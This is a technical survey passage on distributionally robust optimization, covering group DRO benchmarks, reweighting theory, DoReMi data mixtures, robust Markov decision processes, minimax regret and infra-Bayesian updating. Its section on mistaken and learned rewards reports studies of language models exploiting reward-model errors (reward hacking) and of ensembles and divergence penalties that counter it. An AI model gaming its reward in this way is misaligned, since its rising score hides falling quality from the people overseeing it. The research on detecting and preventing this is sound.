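When a model cannot fit all its training data, average training lowers accuracy on the rare group, which makes up less than 1% of the images in CelebA. With early stopping, average training reached 14.2% accuracy on the worst group of the *training* images, against 85.1% for group DRO. On the test images, group DRO's accuracy was 63 points higher on the worst group and 2.8 points lower on average. Early-stopped average training is a weak comparison, though, since average training reached 41.1% on the worst group with the usual settings.

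Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the Waterbirds model with the large penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant, so that training gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

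### Why the weights stop mattering

The zero-loss argument shows that the same models are optimal for both objectives, but not whether reweighting steers training towards a better one among them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for certain kinds of model it does not. Their theorems cover any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the examples and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, including group DRO and CVaR.

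The core of the proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights on the examples affect only the size of these multiples. Suppose a model has three parameters that start at zero and two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which both have a target of 1. Many settings of the parameters fit both examples, including (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But training can only reach sums of multiples of the two inputs, and the only such sum that fits is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). If one example has ten times the weight of the other, the model fits it sooner but still ends up at the same point.

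The result requires linearly independent inputs, a small learning rate and example weights that converge to values above zero. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an average-trained one shrinks to zero. With the usual logistic loss for classification, the parameters instead grow without bound. Whatever the example weights are, linear classifiers still converge to the same boundary, which is the one farthest from the closest training examples.

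A penalty on the parameters helps only if it is large. If a wide network trained with the squared loss and a penalty still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised average training by at most order √ε. This fits the CelebA results, where the penalty that helped group DRO also reduced its training accuracy from 100% to 95.0%.

Zhai and colleagues name two main limitations of their theory. Real networks may not behave like very wide ones, and the theorems assume that training runs for a long time. They accept that stopping early can help on easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies in which robust methods with early stopping did not clearly beat average training in real applications.

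Another reply is that the loss function is at fault. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall more slowly as the model becomes more confident. Under the logistic loss, an example at a distance m on the right side of the boundary has a loss of roughly e^(−m). Giving it ten times the weight has the same effect as reducing m by log 10, or about 2.3, which becomes negligible as m grows during training. If the loss falls like 1/m, the same weight has the effect of dividing m by ten, which matters however long training lasts. Zhai and colleagues note that their theorem extends this remedy, for linear classifiers, to methods whose example weights change during training. They also suggest losses that demand a larger margin for small groups, and pretraining on more data, since in their theory the final model depends on the examples and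 the starting point.

### Simply rebalancing the data

A designer with group labels can also balance the data before training, either by sampling every group equally often, which amounts to fixed weights, or by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but the theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not apply to it, because a discarded example has weight zero and no longer constrains the model.

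Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies with those from the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues.

| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
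|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Average training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal sampling of groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Average training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Discarding examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
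| Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

The results for average training differ most between the studies. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and group DRO's lead over average training shrank from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI the lead stayed at about 10 points. They suspect that this has to do with negation words being a useful clue in only a small proportion of that dataset's examples.

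The fourth dataset was CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Averaged over all four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for average training, 78.4% for equal sampling, 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO. Without MultiNLI, group DRO averaged 81.3% and discarding 82.2%. Discarding was about seven times faster than group DRO.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. In these comparisons, even average training used a group-labelled validation set, a separate sample for choosing settings and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell by 14.9 points, which put it below average training with a group-labelled validation set.

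A more recent comparison is less favourable to group DRO. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, 2026) trained text classifiers on two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech, each drawn from two sources. The positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and they reversed the ratio for testing. They tuned each method with 16 random searches and repeated the best setting with five random seeds. Mean worst-group accuracy was 0.57 for both average-case training and group DRO, 0.64 when they repeated examples from the smaller groups, and 0.65 when they discarded examples from the larger ones.

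### Choosing what a language model reads

Language modelling suits DRO better in one respect. Several different words can often follow a given text, so the loss cannot reach zero, and a model of limited size has to trade off performance on one kind of text against another. But this unpredictability also makes some text harder for any model to predict, so an adversary that weights text by raw loss will concentrate on the least predictable text, whether or not the model can learn anything from it.

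Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, dealt with this by comparing two models of 280 million parameters each. They trained the first, the reference model, in the ordinary way. They trained the second with group DRO, where the groups were domains such as Wikipedia, books and computer code, and the loss was the second model's loss minus the reference model's. A large difference indicates text that a model of this size can learn but the second model hasn't yet. The measure resembles regret, except that the reference model need not be the best achievable one. They kept only the domain weights, averaged over training, and used them to set the data mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

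On The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, this mixture raised average accuracy on five question-answering and reading tasks by 6.5 points over the default mixture. The large model matched the default's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, and training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61% and the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the model predicted text from all 22 domains better than it did with the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that what the model learns from the other text helps it predict them.

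The Pile's makers chose its default mixture by judgement rather than tuning. Xie and colleagues also tested DoReMi on the GLaM dataset, whose developers had tuned its mixture on some of the tasks used in the test. One round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round matched the tuned mixture without using the tasks to choose the weights, and with much less computation than training many models on different mixtures. The weights can vary with the models used to find them. When the reference and proxy models each had a billion parameters, DoReMi put most of the extra weight on a different domain. The final model has no worst-case guarantee, because its training minimises the average loss under a fixed mixture.

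### Mixing the worst case with the average

Developers also use groups when they train a model on human preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) starts from a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and calculates the loss separately for each group of people. Minimising only the worst group's loss can harm the average, so the paper proposes the objective

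(1 − χ) × weighted average of the group losses + χ × largest group loss

where χ lies between 0 and 1. At χ = 0 this is average training with chosen group weights, and at χ = 1 it is group DRO. In between, it is the worst case over a smaller set of mixtures, in which every group is guaranteed a share of at least 1 − χ times its original weight.

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, used DRO to reduce social bias while fine-tuning BERT-type models. They note that existing methods need lists of words for each kind of bias or handle only one demographic category at a time. Their method finds groups of sentences automatically and averages only the highest losses within each group. They report less bias than with average-case training and earlier DRO methods, with little loss of language ability.

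Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, measured the benefit of restraining the adversary. They pretrained a speech recogniser on unlabelled recordings by having it predict hidden stretches of sound. Four random codebooks turned the sounds into four sets of labels, and each codebook was a group. They restrained the adversary by subtracting from its payoff λ times the KL divergence between its weights and equal weights. The adversary's best weight for each codebook is then proportional to e^(loss/λ), which gives a smoothed version of the worst case.

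In one training step with the penalty, the four codebooks' losses ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and their weights from 0.23 to 0.28. Without the penalty, one codebook had all the weight in a step where the losses ranged only from 3.29 to 3.35. The average word error rate across five languages was 8.9% with equal weights and 9.1% with the pure worst case. All three penalised versions did better, with 8.4% at λ = 1 and 8.6% at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5.

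### Reasoning and distillation in 2026

In reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, a language model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program rewards the correct answers. Standard training gives every problem equal weight and the same number of attempts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sorted problems into bins during training by how often the model had recently solved them. One version of their method strengthened the updates from bins with a high running average loss. The other kept the average at four attempts per problem but moved attempts towards harder bins. They motivate this with a simple calculation in which the noise in the updates is lowest when each bin's number of attempts is proportional to the square root of its variance, so a bin with four times the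 variance should get twice as many attempts.

The main experiments used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. With the reweighted updates, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. Reallocating the attempts instead gave similar gains. These figures compare each run's best checkpoint with standard training alone, so they don't show whether the worst-case principle did better than simpler ways of favouring unsolved problems. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with group DRO over fixed classes of problems and 39.6% with the new method. Group DRO concentrated on about 12 groups, while the new method stayed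 spread across about 24. Because the bins in the main experiments change as the model improves, the results also don't guarantee performance on any fixed set of distributions.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, compared group DRO with stronger baselines. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters to imitate three specialist teachers, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. The student writes an answer, the teacher for that subject scores it word by word, and the gap between their predictions is the loss. The scheduler divides a limited training budget among the subjects.

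Plain group DRO beat a fixed division on all six of their benchmarks, but its average rank among the seven methods was 3.42, behind two schedulers that follow how fast each subject is improving, which averaged 2.58 and 2.67. Chen and colleagues traced its weakness to three causes. Each subject's loss was estimated from a few answers, so the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps, often because of noise. A brief spike in the programming loss nearly doubled that subject's weight, which then stayed high for the rest of training. Because the teachers' losses have different scales, a version using raw losses eventually gave the whole budget to programming and almost none to instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its own best level.

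Their redesigned scheduler reacts only weakly to differences within the noise, clips sudden spikes, and defines the worst subject as the one that has slipped furthest from its own best loss. It had an average rank of 1.50 over three seeds and came first on five benchmarks, but not on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. On the 2024 questions of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, it scored 26.7%, against 24.8% for the best competing method and 23.9% for plain group DRO. When Chen and colleagues removed only the part that favours the worst subject, a single run still scored 26.2%. Most of the AIME lead over the competing methods therefore came from handling noise and spikes, and only about a quarter from the worst-case objective.

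## Planning against a set of possible worlds or reward functions

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. A small error in its model of the environment can therefore lead it into situations it would otherwise have avoided, where later errors do more harm.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The agent seeks the highest expected total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value for some discount factor γ below 1. Planners solve an MDP by finding v(s), the best expected total from each state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

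v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Developers usually estimate P from a limited record of past transitions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities need not do well under others close to them. A robust MDP therefore has an uncertainty set of transition tables, and the planner looks for the policy whose worst expected total over that set is highest. The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) gave it its standard form:

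v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) contains the transition probabilities that the designer considers possible after action a in state s, and the planner uses the worst of them at every step. A program solves the equation by starting from any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 passes. As with DRO, the computed worst case is a lower bound on the policy's true return whenever the set contains the true transition probabilities.

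Worst-case assumptions compound over the steps of a plan. Suppose a robot must pass ten doors, and its estimated chance of passing each one is between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.8 per door, it passes all ten 10.7% of the time. The robust planner assumes 0.7 at every door and calculates 2.8%. If the ten estimates come from separate data, they are unlikely all to be too high.

### An adversary that chooses separately at each state

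The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose transition probabilities at each state independently of its choices at other states. An uncertainty set that permits this is called rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. In the version above, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) named a weaker version, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses once per state, before it sees the action. The best policy may then have to randomise.

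Rectangularity makes planning tractable because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP. It has the same states, its actions are choices of transition probabilities, and its rewards are the agent's losses. Standard methods can then find the adversary's best reply state by state. For closed, convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that some policy that ignores history is optimal from every starting state, and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first.

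The drawback is that the set must include combinations nobody believes in. Suppose a drone has five minutes of battery and must fly to a pad and back. A steady wind blows along the route, but the planner doesn't know in which direction. A leg takes one minute with the wind and three against it, so the round trip takes four minutes either way and the drone always gets home. If a completed trip earns 1, a crash −1 and staying on the ground 0, the planner should fly.

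A planner that uses a rectangular set keeps the drone on the ground. In the worst case for the outward leg, the drone meets a headwind and has two minutes of battery left. In the worst case for the return leg, it meets a headwind again and crashes. The transition table behind this forecast takes its outward leg from one wind and its return leg from the other, as if a constant wind could reverse halfway. Neither wind produces this table, but any rectangular set that contains both winds also contains it.

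In this small case a designer could repair the set by hand, since a drone that lands with two minutes left must have flown into a headwind. But in general, this repair means adding everything the agent has learned so far to the state, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable.

The planner can also lose the benefit of learning. Suppose the drone makes repeated drops, steering left or right at each, and the same direction is always correct because the prevailing wind never changes. Grand-Clément analyses an abstract version with one choice every two steps and a reward of 1 after each correct choice. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 4.74. The best policy that ignores history tosses a coin each time and has an expected return of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once, observes the result and then always chooses the correct direction has an expected return of 4.29.

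The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37, which is correct if the wind may switch before every drop, because past drops then carry no information about the next one. If the designer also includes a gusty wind that blows each way at random with equal probability, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, even if the type of wind never changes.

Rectangular planning is the right tool for hazards that vary. Grand-Clément proves that when the adversary may choose afresh at each state and each step, every uncertainty set is equivalent to its rectangular version. A process with two states, where the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same, shows how much this freedom matters. One transition table sends everything to the first state, the other sends everything to the second, and the adversary may use either table or any mixture of them. At γ = 0.9, an adversary that must pick one mixture permanently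 can limit the agent's return to about 4.99 out of a possible 10, while one that can alternate between the tables can reduce it to 0.

### Planning without rectangularity

Without the assumption, even computing a fixed policy's worst-case return over a convex uncertainty set is NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case.

One proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Goh and colleagues, uses the problem of deciding whether a network of n junctions and one-way streets has a tour that visits each junction exactly once. The junctions become states, and the agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at the starting junction. The adversary chooses how traffic flows along the streets, but the probabilities entering each junction, like those leaving it, must add up to 1. This rule ties the junctions together, so the set isn't rectangular. The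 adversary tries to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, but the rule limits the average time between visits to n steps. The return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can force it that low only if a full tour exists. A fast way to compute the worst-case return would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether there is a tour.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular sets lack the Bellman operators that make repeated passes converge to the answer. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular, or becomes so when all mixtures of its members are added. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly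 finds that if a non-rectangular model works with dynamic programming, one can construct an equivalent rectangular model.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to restrain the adversary while keeping the equation usable. In the model called "lightning does not strike twice", the transition probabilities may depart from their estimated values at most k times. The planner adds a counter of past departures to the state and solves an ordinary game on the slightly larger set of states. In the example with ten doors, allowing two departures raises the worst case from 2.8% to 0.7² × 0.8⁸, or 8.2%. However, the agent must know how many departures have happened, and it can seldom tell from a single transition which probabilities produced it.

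*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) treats the transition probabilities and rewards as random quantities whose distribution is uncertain. This lets a designer include information about their means or their distance from past data, but the method still assumes that uncertainty at different states is independent.

An agent can also track its beliefs about the environment instead of planning for the worst case. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) studies agents that see only part of the state and act in an environment that has changed in an unknown way. The agent holds a joint belief about the current state and the change, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. A drone that planned this way would recognise the headwind on its way out and expect a tailwind home. Ceriscioli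 and Mohan prove that value remains a piecewise linear function of the belief, so standard planning methods that rely on this property still apply. But the resulting policy is again an average-case one, and depends on the agent's prior distribution over possible changes.

### Worst-case and regret criteria over reward functions

A designer can also be unsure what the agent should be rewarded for. This is in one respect easier to handle than uncertainty about transition probabilities, because a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. It equals the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Changing a transition probability has a more complicated effect because it can alter how often the agent visits every later state.

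Because of this linearity, worst-case planning doesn't require rectangularity. If the designer lists K candidate reward functions, the planner chooses the frequencies μ that maximize t, subject to the return being at least t under every candidate. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The problem becomes hard again when rewards and transitions are both uncertain and the reward depends on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

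The return an agent can guarantee also depends on what it can observe. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the designer doesn't know which is which. At γ = 0.9, an agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee an expected return of only 5 out of a possible 10, by choosing between the actions with equal probability. An agent that sees its rewards can guarantee 9.5, because its first action, also chosen at random, reveals which one is rewarded. Policies are usually defined as depending only on states and actions, which suits agents that get no reward signal once they are in use.

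In this setting, maximin tends to fail by making the agent do nothing. Suppose an agent can carry out a task or do nothing. The task is worth 10 under reward function A and −1 under B, and doing nothing is worth 0 under both. Under maximin, the agent does nothing. The largest regret is 1 for doing the task and 10 for doing nothing, so under minimax regret the agent does the task.

The example also shows a flaw in comparing scores across reward functions. Adding 5 to every outcome under B gives 4 for the task and 5 for doing nothing, so B still ranks doing nothing higher. But the worst score for the task is now 4, against 0 for doing nothing, so maximin switches to the task. Such shifts don't affect regret, since the best achievable score moves by the same amount, but changes of scale do. If B's original values are multiplied by 100, the task has a regret of 100 and minimax regret favors doing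 nothing.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret when a designer can state rewards only roughly. The designer gives bounds on the rewards, and the program finds the minimax-regret policy over all reward functions within them. If the regret is too large, the program asks the designer whether a particular reward is above a particular number, choosing the question by how much the answer could reduce the regret. In their experiments, this produced near-optimal policies without specifying the whole reward function precisely. The designer can also use the regret to decide when to stop answering questions, because it limits how much further answers could improve the policy.

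Minimax regret takes more computation than worst-case return. With K listed candidates, the planner solves K ordinary MDPs to find the best achievable return under each, and then one linear program. With a continuous range of reward functions, the adversary has to find the reward function that gives the largest regret. Regret is a convex function of the rewards, so its maximum lies at a corner of the range, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain rewards. *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

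### Mistaken and learned rewards

A designer who writes down an exact reward function may still have overlooked something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer tested it in certain training environments and chose it because it led to good behaviour there. Any reward function that rates this behaviour as good is therefore a plausible candidate for the intended one. The reward for features that never occurred in those environments remains almost unconstrained.

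Their planner samples reward functions from the resulting distribution and chooses the path whose worst score over the sample is highest. They tested it in a grid world where the designer had written rewards for several kinds of terrain but had not thought of lava. An agent that took the written rewards literally would cross the lava when that was the shorter way. The cautious planner generally went around, because some of the sampled reward functions made lava very bad. It would also avoid a new surface that was harmless, and if every route to the goal crossed unfamiliar ground, the agent would tend to stay where it was.

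Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The resulting reward model has errors, and a language model trained to score well on it tends to exploit them, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and scored each answer by the lowest of their ratings, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A separate, larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, these scoring methods almost eliminated the decline in quality and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the methods always reduced the decline, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original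 model prevented it without reducing performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members had different random seeds in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made the same mistake, which taking the minimum of their scores cannot correct.

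Taking the minimum can also make training too cautious. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed ratings is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. Suppose an unusual answer is worth 1.0 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, while a conventional answer is worth 0.5 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected lowest rating is −0.16 for the unusual answer and 0.27 for the conventional one, so training favours the conventional answer even though it is worth less.

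In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define the possible true rewards by an assumption instead of a list of candidates. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have correlation c over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than under the base policy.

A short calculation shows how the worst case behaves. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and otherwise unknown. Let g be the new policy's gain on the proxy, and let D be the average squared relative change in how often it visits each state and action, which is a χ²-divergence without the factor ½. The adversary chooses the remainder, and the lowest true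 gain it can force is

c × g − √(1 − c²) × √(D − g²)

Suppose the correlation c is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If the χ²-divergence D is 1, the smallest value that allows this gain, the true gain is at least 0.8. If D is 5, the true gain can be as low as 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The proxy gain is the same in both cases, so the designer has to track how far the behaviour has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising D directly. In four realistic settings, including training a language model on human preferences, this prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on the choice of actions. The guarantee depends on the assumed correlation, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward.

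### Agents whose hypotheses are all incomplete

All these methods assume that the true environment or reward function is in the set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider it unrealistic to make the similar assumption that one of an agent's models exactly describes the physical world, because an exact description would have an astronomically large number of states and require far more computation than the agent has. They propose hypotheses that describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open.

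The decision rule behind this kind of planning is older. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989) models people who hold a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. The paper derives this rule from axioms about preferences, one of which is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options should like a mixture of them at least as much, since mixing can hedge against the uncertainty.

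The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution justifies both choices, since the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires the same of yellow, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. The maxmin rule makes both choices, because the worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

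The difficulty comes when the person learns something. Suppose they hold the bet on "black or yellow", someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow, and they may now switch to "red or yellow". The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The probability of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the person switches, although they had planned not to and could have anticipated the announcement.

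Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) avoids such reversals by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular, so that any belief about the announcement can be combined with any belief about what follows it. In the urn example, this allows a distribution in which yellow has probability 0 and red is certain once yellow is excluded. All 90 balls would then have to be red, although everyone knows that only 30 are. The reversing wind in the drone example arises in the same way.

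Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in a series of online posts from 2020, instead changes how the agent updates. After an observation, the agent keeps the probabilities of the remaining outcomes under each distribution in the set, without rescaling them. For each distribution, it also keeps a constant equal to what its plan would have earned in the excluded cases, weighted by their probability.

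In the urn, let b be the probability of black, between 0 and 2/3. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − b. Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so the constant is 2/3 − b. After the announcement, staying with black is worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 for any b. Switching to red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3, so the person stays with black, as planned. A final step rescales all the values together without changing their order.

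One objection is that the choice now depends on payoffs in events that the agent knows did not happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the same rule would favour red after the same announcement. Defenders can reply that the agent is carrying out the plan it judged best in advance, and that an agent who updates each distribution separately can predictably abandon good plans. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter. Under the maxmin rule, an agent cannot both follow its advance plan and ignore payoffs in events that did not happen for every set of distributions.

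Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper studies learning rather than updating. On each round the agent picks an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward, which is a known function of the action and outcome. A hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to each action, and Nature may pick any member of that set on each round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. A household robot's hypothesis, for instance, could contain a single distribution for how objects move and a set of distributions for what people will do.

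Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the highest worst-case expected reward that any action can guarantee under each hypothesis. This benchmark is therefore lower than the best achievable score in the true environment. They chose it because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length in some robust MDPs.

Their algorithm relies on a forecaster that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who, if the hypothesis is true, wins money when the forecasts stray from what it allows. The forecaster sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can end up with more than this total, which limits the total error of the forecasts. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is ln(200,000), or about 12.2, for any number of rounds, where each round can add up to 1. Another bettor wins money whenever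 the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent gets.

The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn close to what the hypotheses guarantee or help to tell the hypotheses apart. A problem's difficulty depends on how far earnings can fall short of that guarantee when the average forecast error is ε². If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

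For episodic robust MDPs with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret bound is about √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, and the old one by a factor of 4.6. Part of the improvement in H comes from an added limit on the total reward in an episode.

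Appel and Kosoy address the common worry that planning for the worst case makes an agent too pessimistic when its world is not adversarial. They argue that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If one true hypothesis guarantees only that an action's reward is at least 0.2, and another guarantees at least 0.7, the agent learns to expect 0.7. It has no such assurance about regularities that none of its hypotheses express. The agent still needs a true hypothesis that is informative, because one that permits every outcome is always true but guarantees almost nothing.

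The setting excludes some of the dangers that motivate caution. A hypothesis constrains every round in the same way, regardless of what happened earlier, so no mistake can permanently lower the guaranteed reward. The reward function is also known, which rules out the errors that inverse reward design and reward-model ensembles try to catch.

Computation is the other obstacle. Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient algorithm, and leave open whether a polynomial-time one can match their √T rate for robust MDPs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this question in the simplest case, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a set of options. It distinguishes learners whose regret grows more slowly than T from learners that also run in polynomial time and whose regret is at most a polynomial in the problem size times T^c, for some fixed c < 1.

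## Measuring regret instead of loss

A worst-case objective steers training towards the distribution with the highest loss, whether the model is failing at something it could learn or the outcomes are too unpredictable for any model to do well. Regret separates these cases by subtracting the lowest loss that any available model reaches on that distribution, which leaves only the loss that a different model would have avoided.

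### Subtracting the noise

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small estimation problem. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared distance from the number produced.

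| Estimate | Loss, always 0.1 | Loss, coin | Worst loss | Regret, always 0.1 | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Even the ideal estimate for the coin, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25, because the coin never lands on 0.5. This noise makes the coin the worst case for both estimates, so DRO selects 0.6. Compared with 0.3, that choice lowers the coin's loss by 0.03 and raises the other distribution's loss by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3. The objectives still differ if the learner can choose any number. DRO then selects 0.5, the coin's mean, regardless of the other distribution, while minimax regret selects 0.3, halfway between the two means.

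With squared loss, the noise always separates out in this way. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) write the expected loss as the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome, plus the variance of the outcomes. No model can change the variance, but it differs between distributions, so it distorts comparisons of their losses. They show that minimising the worst regret is the same as minimising the worst squared distance to the true averages, after subtracting the smallest distance that any available model achieves in each distribution.

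Whether to subtract the noise also depends on what the loss measures. If the two distributions were groups of patients and the loss measured harm to them, someone could reasonably want to help the group that ends up worst off, even if the other group did much worse as a result. Regret is the better measure for a designer who wants the model to be as accurate as possible on each distribution.

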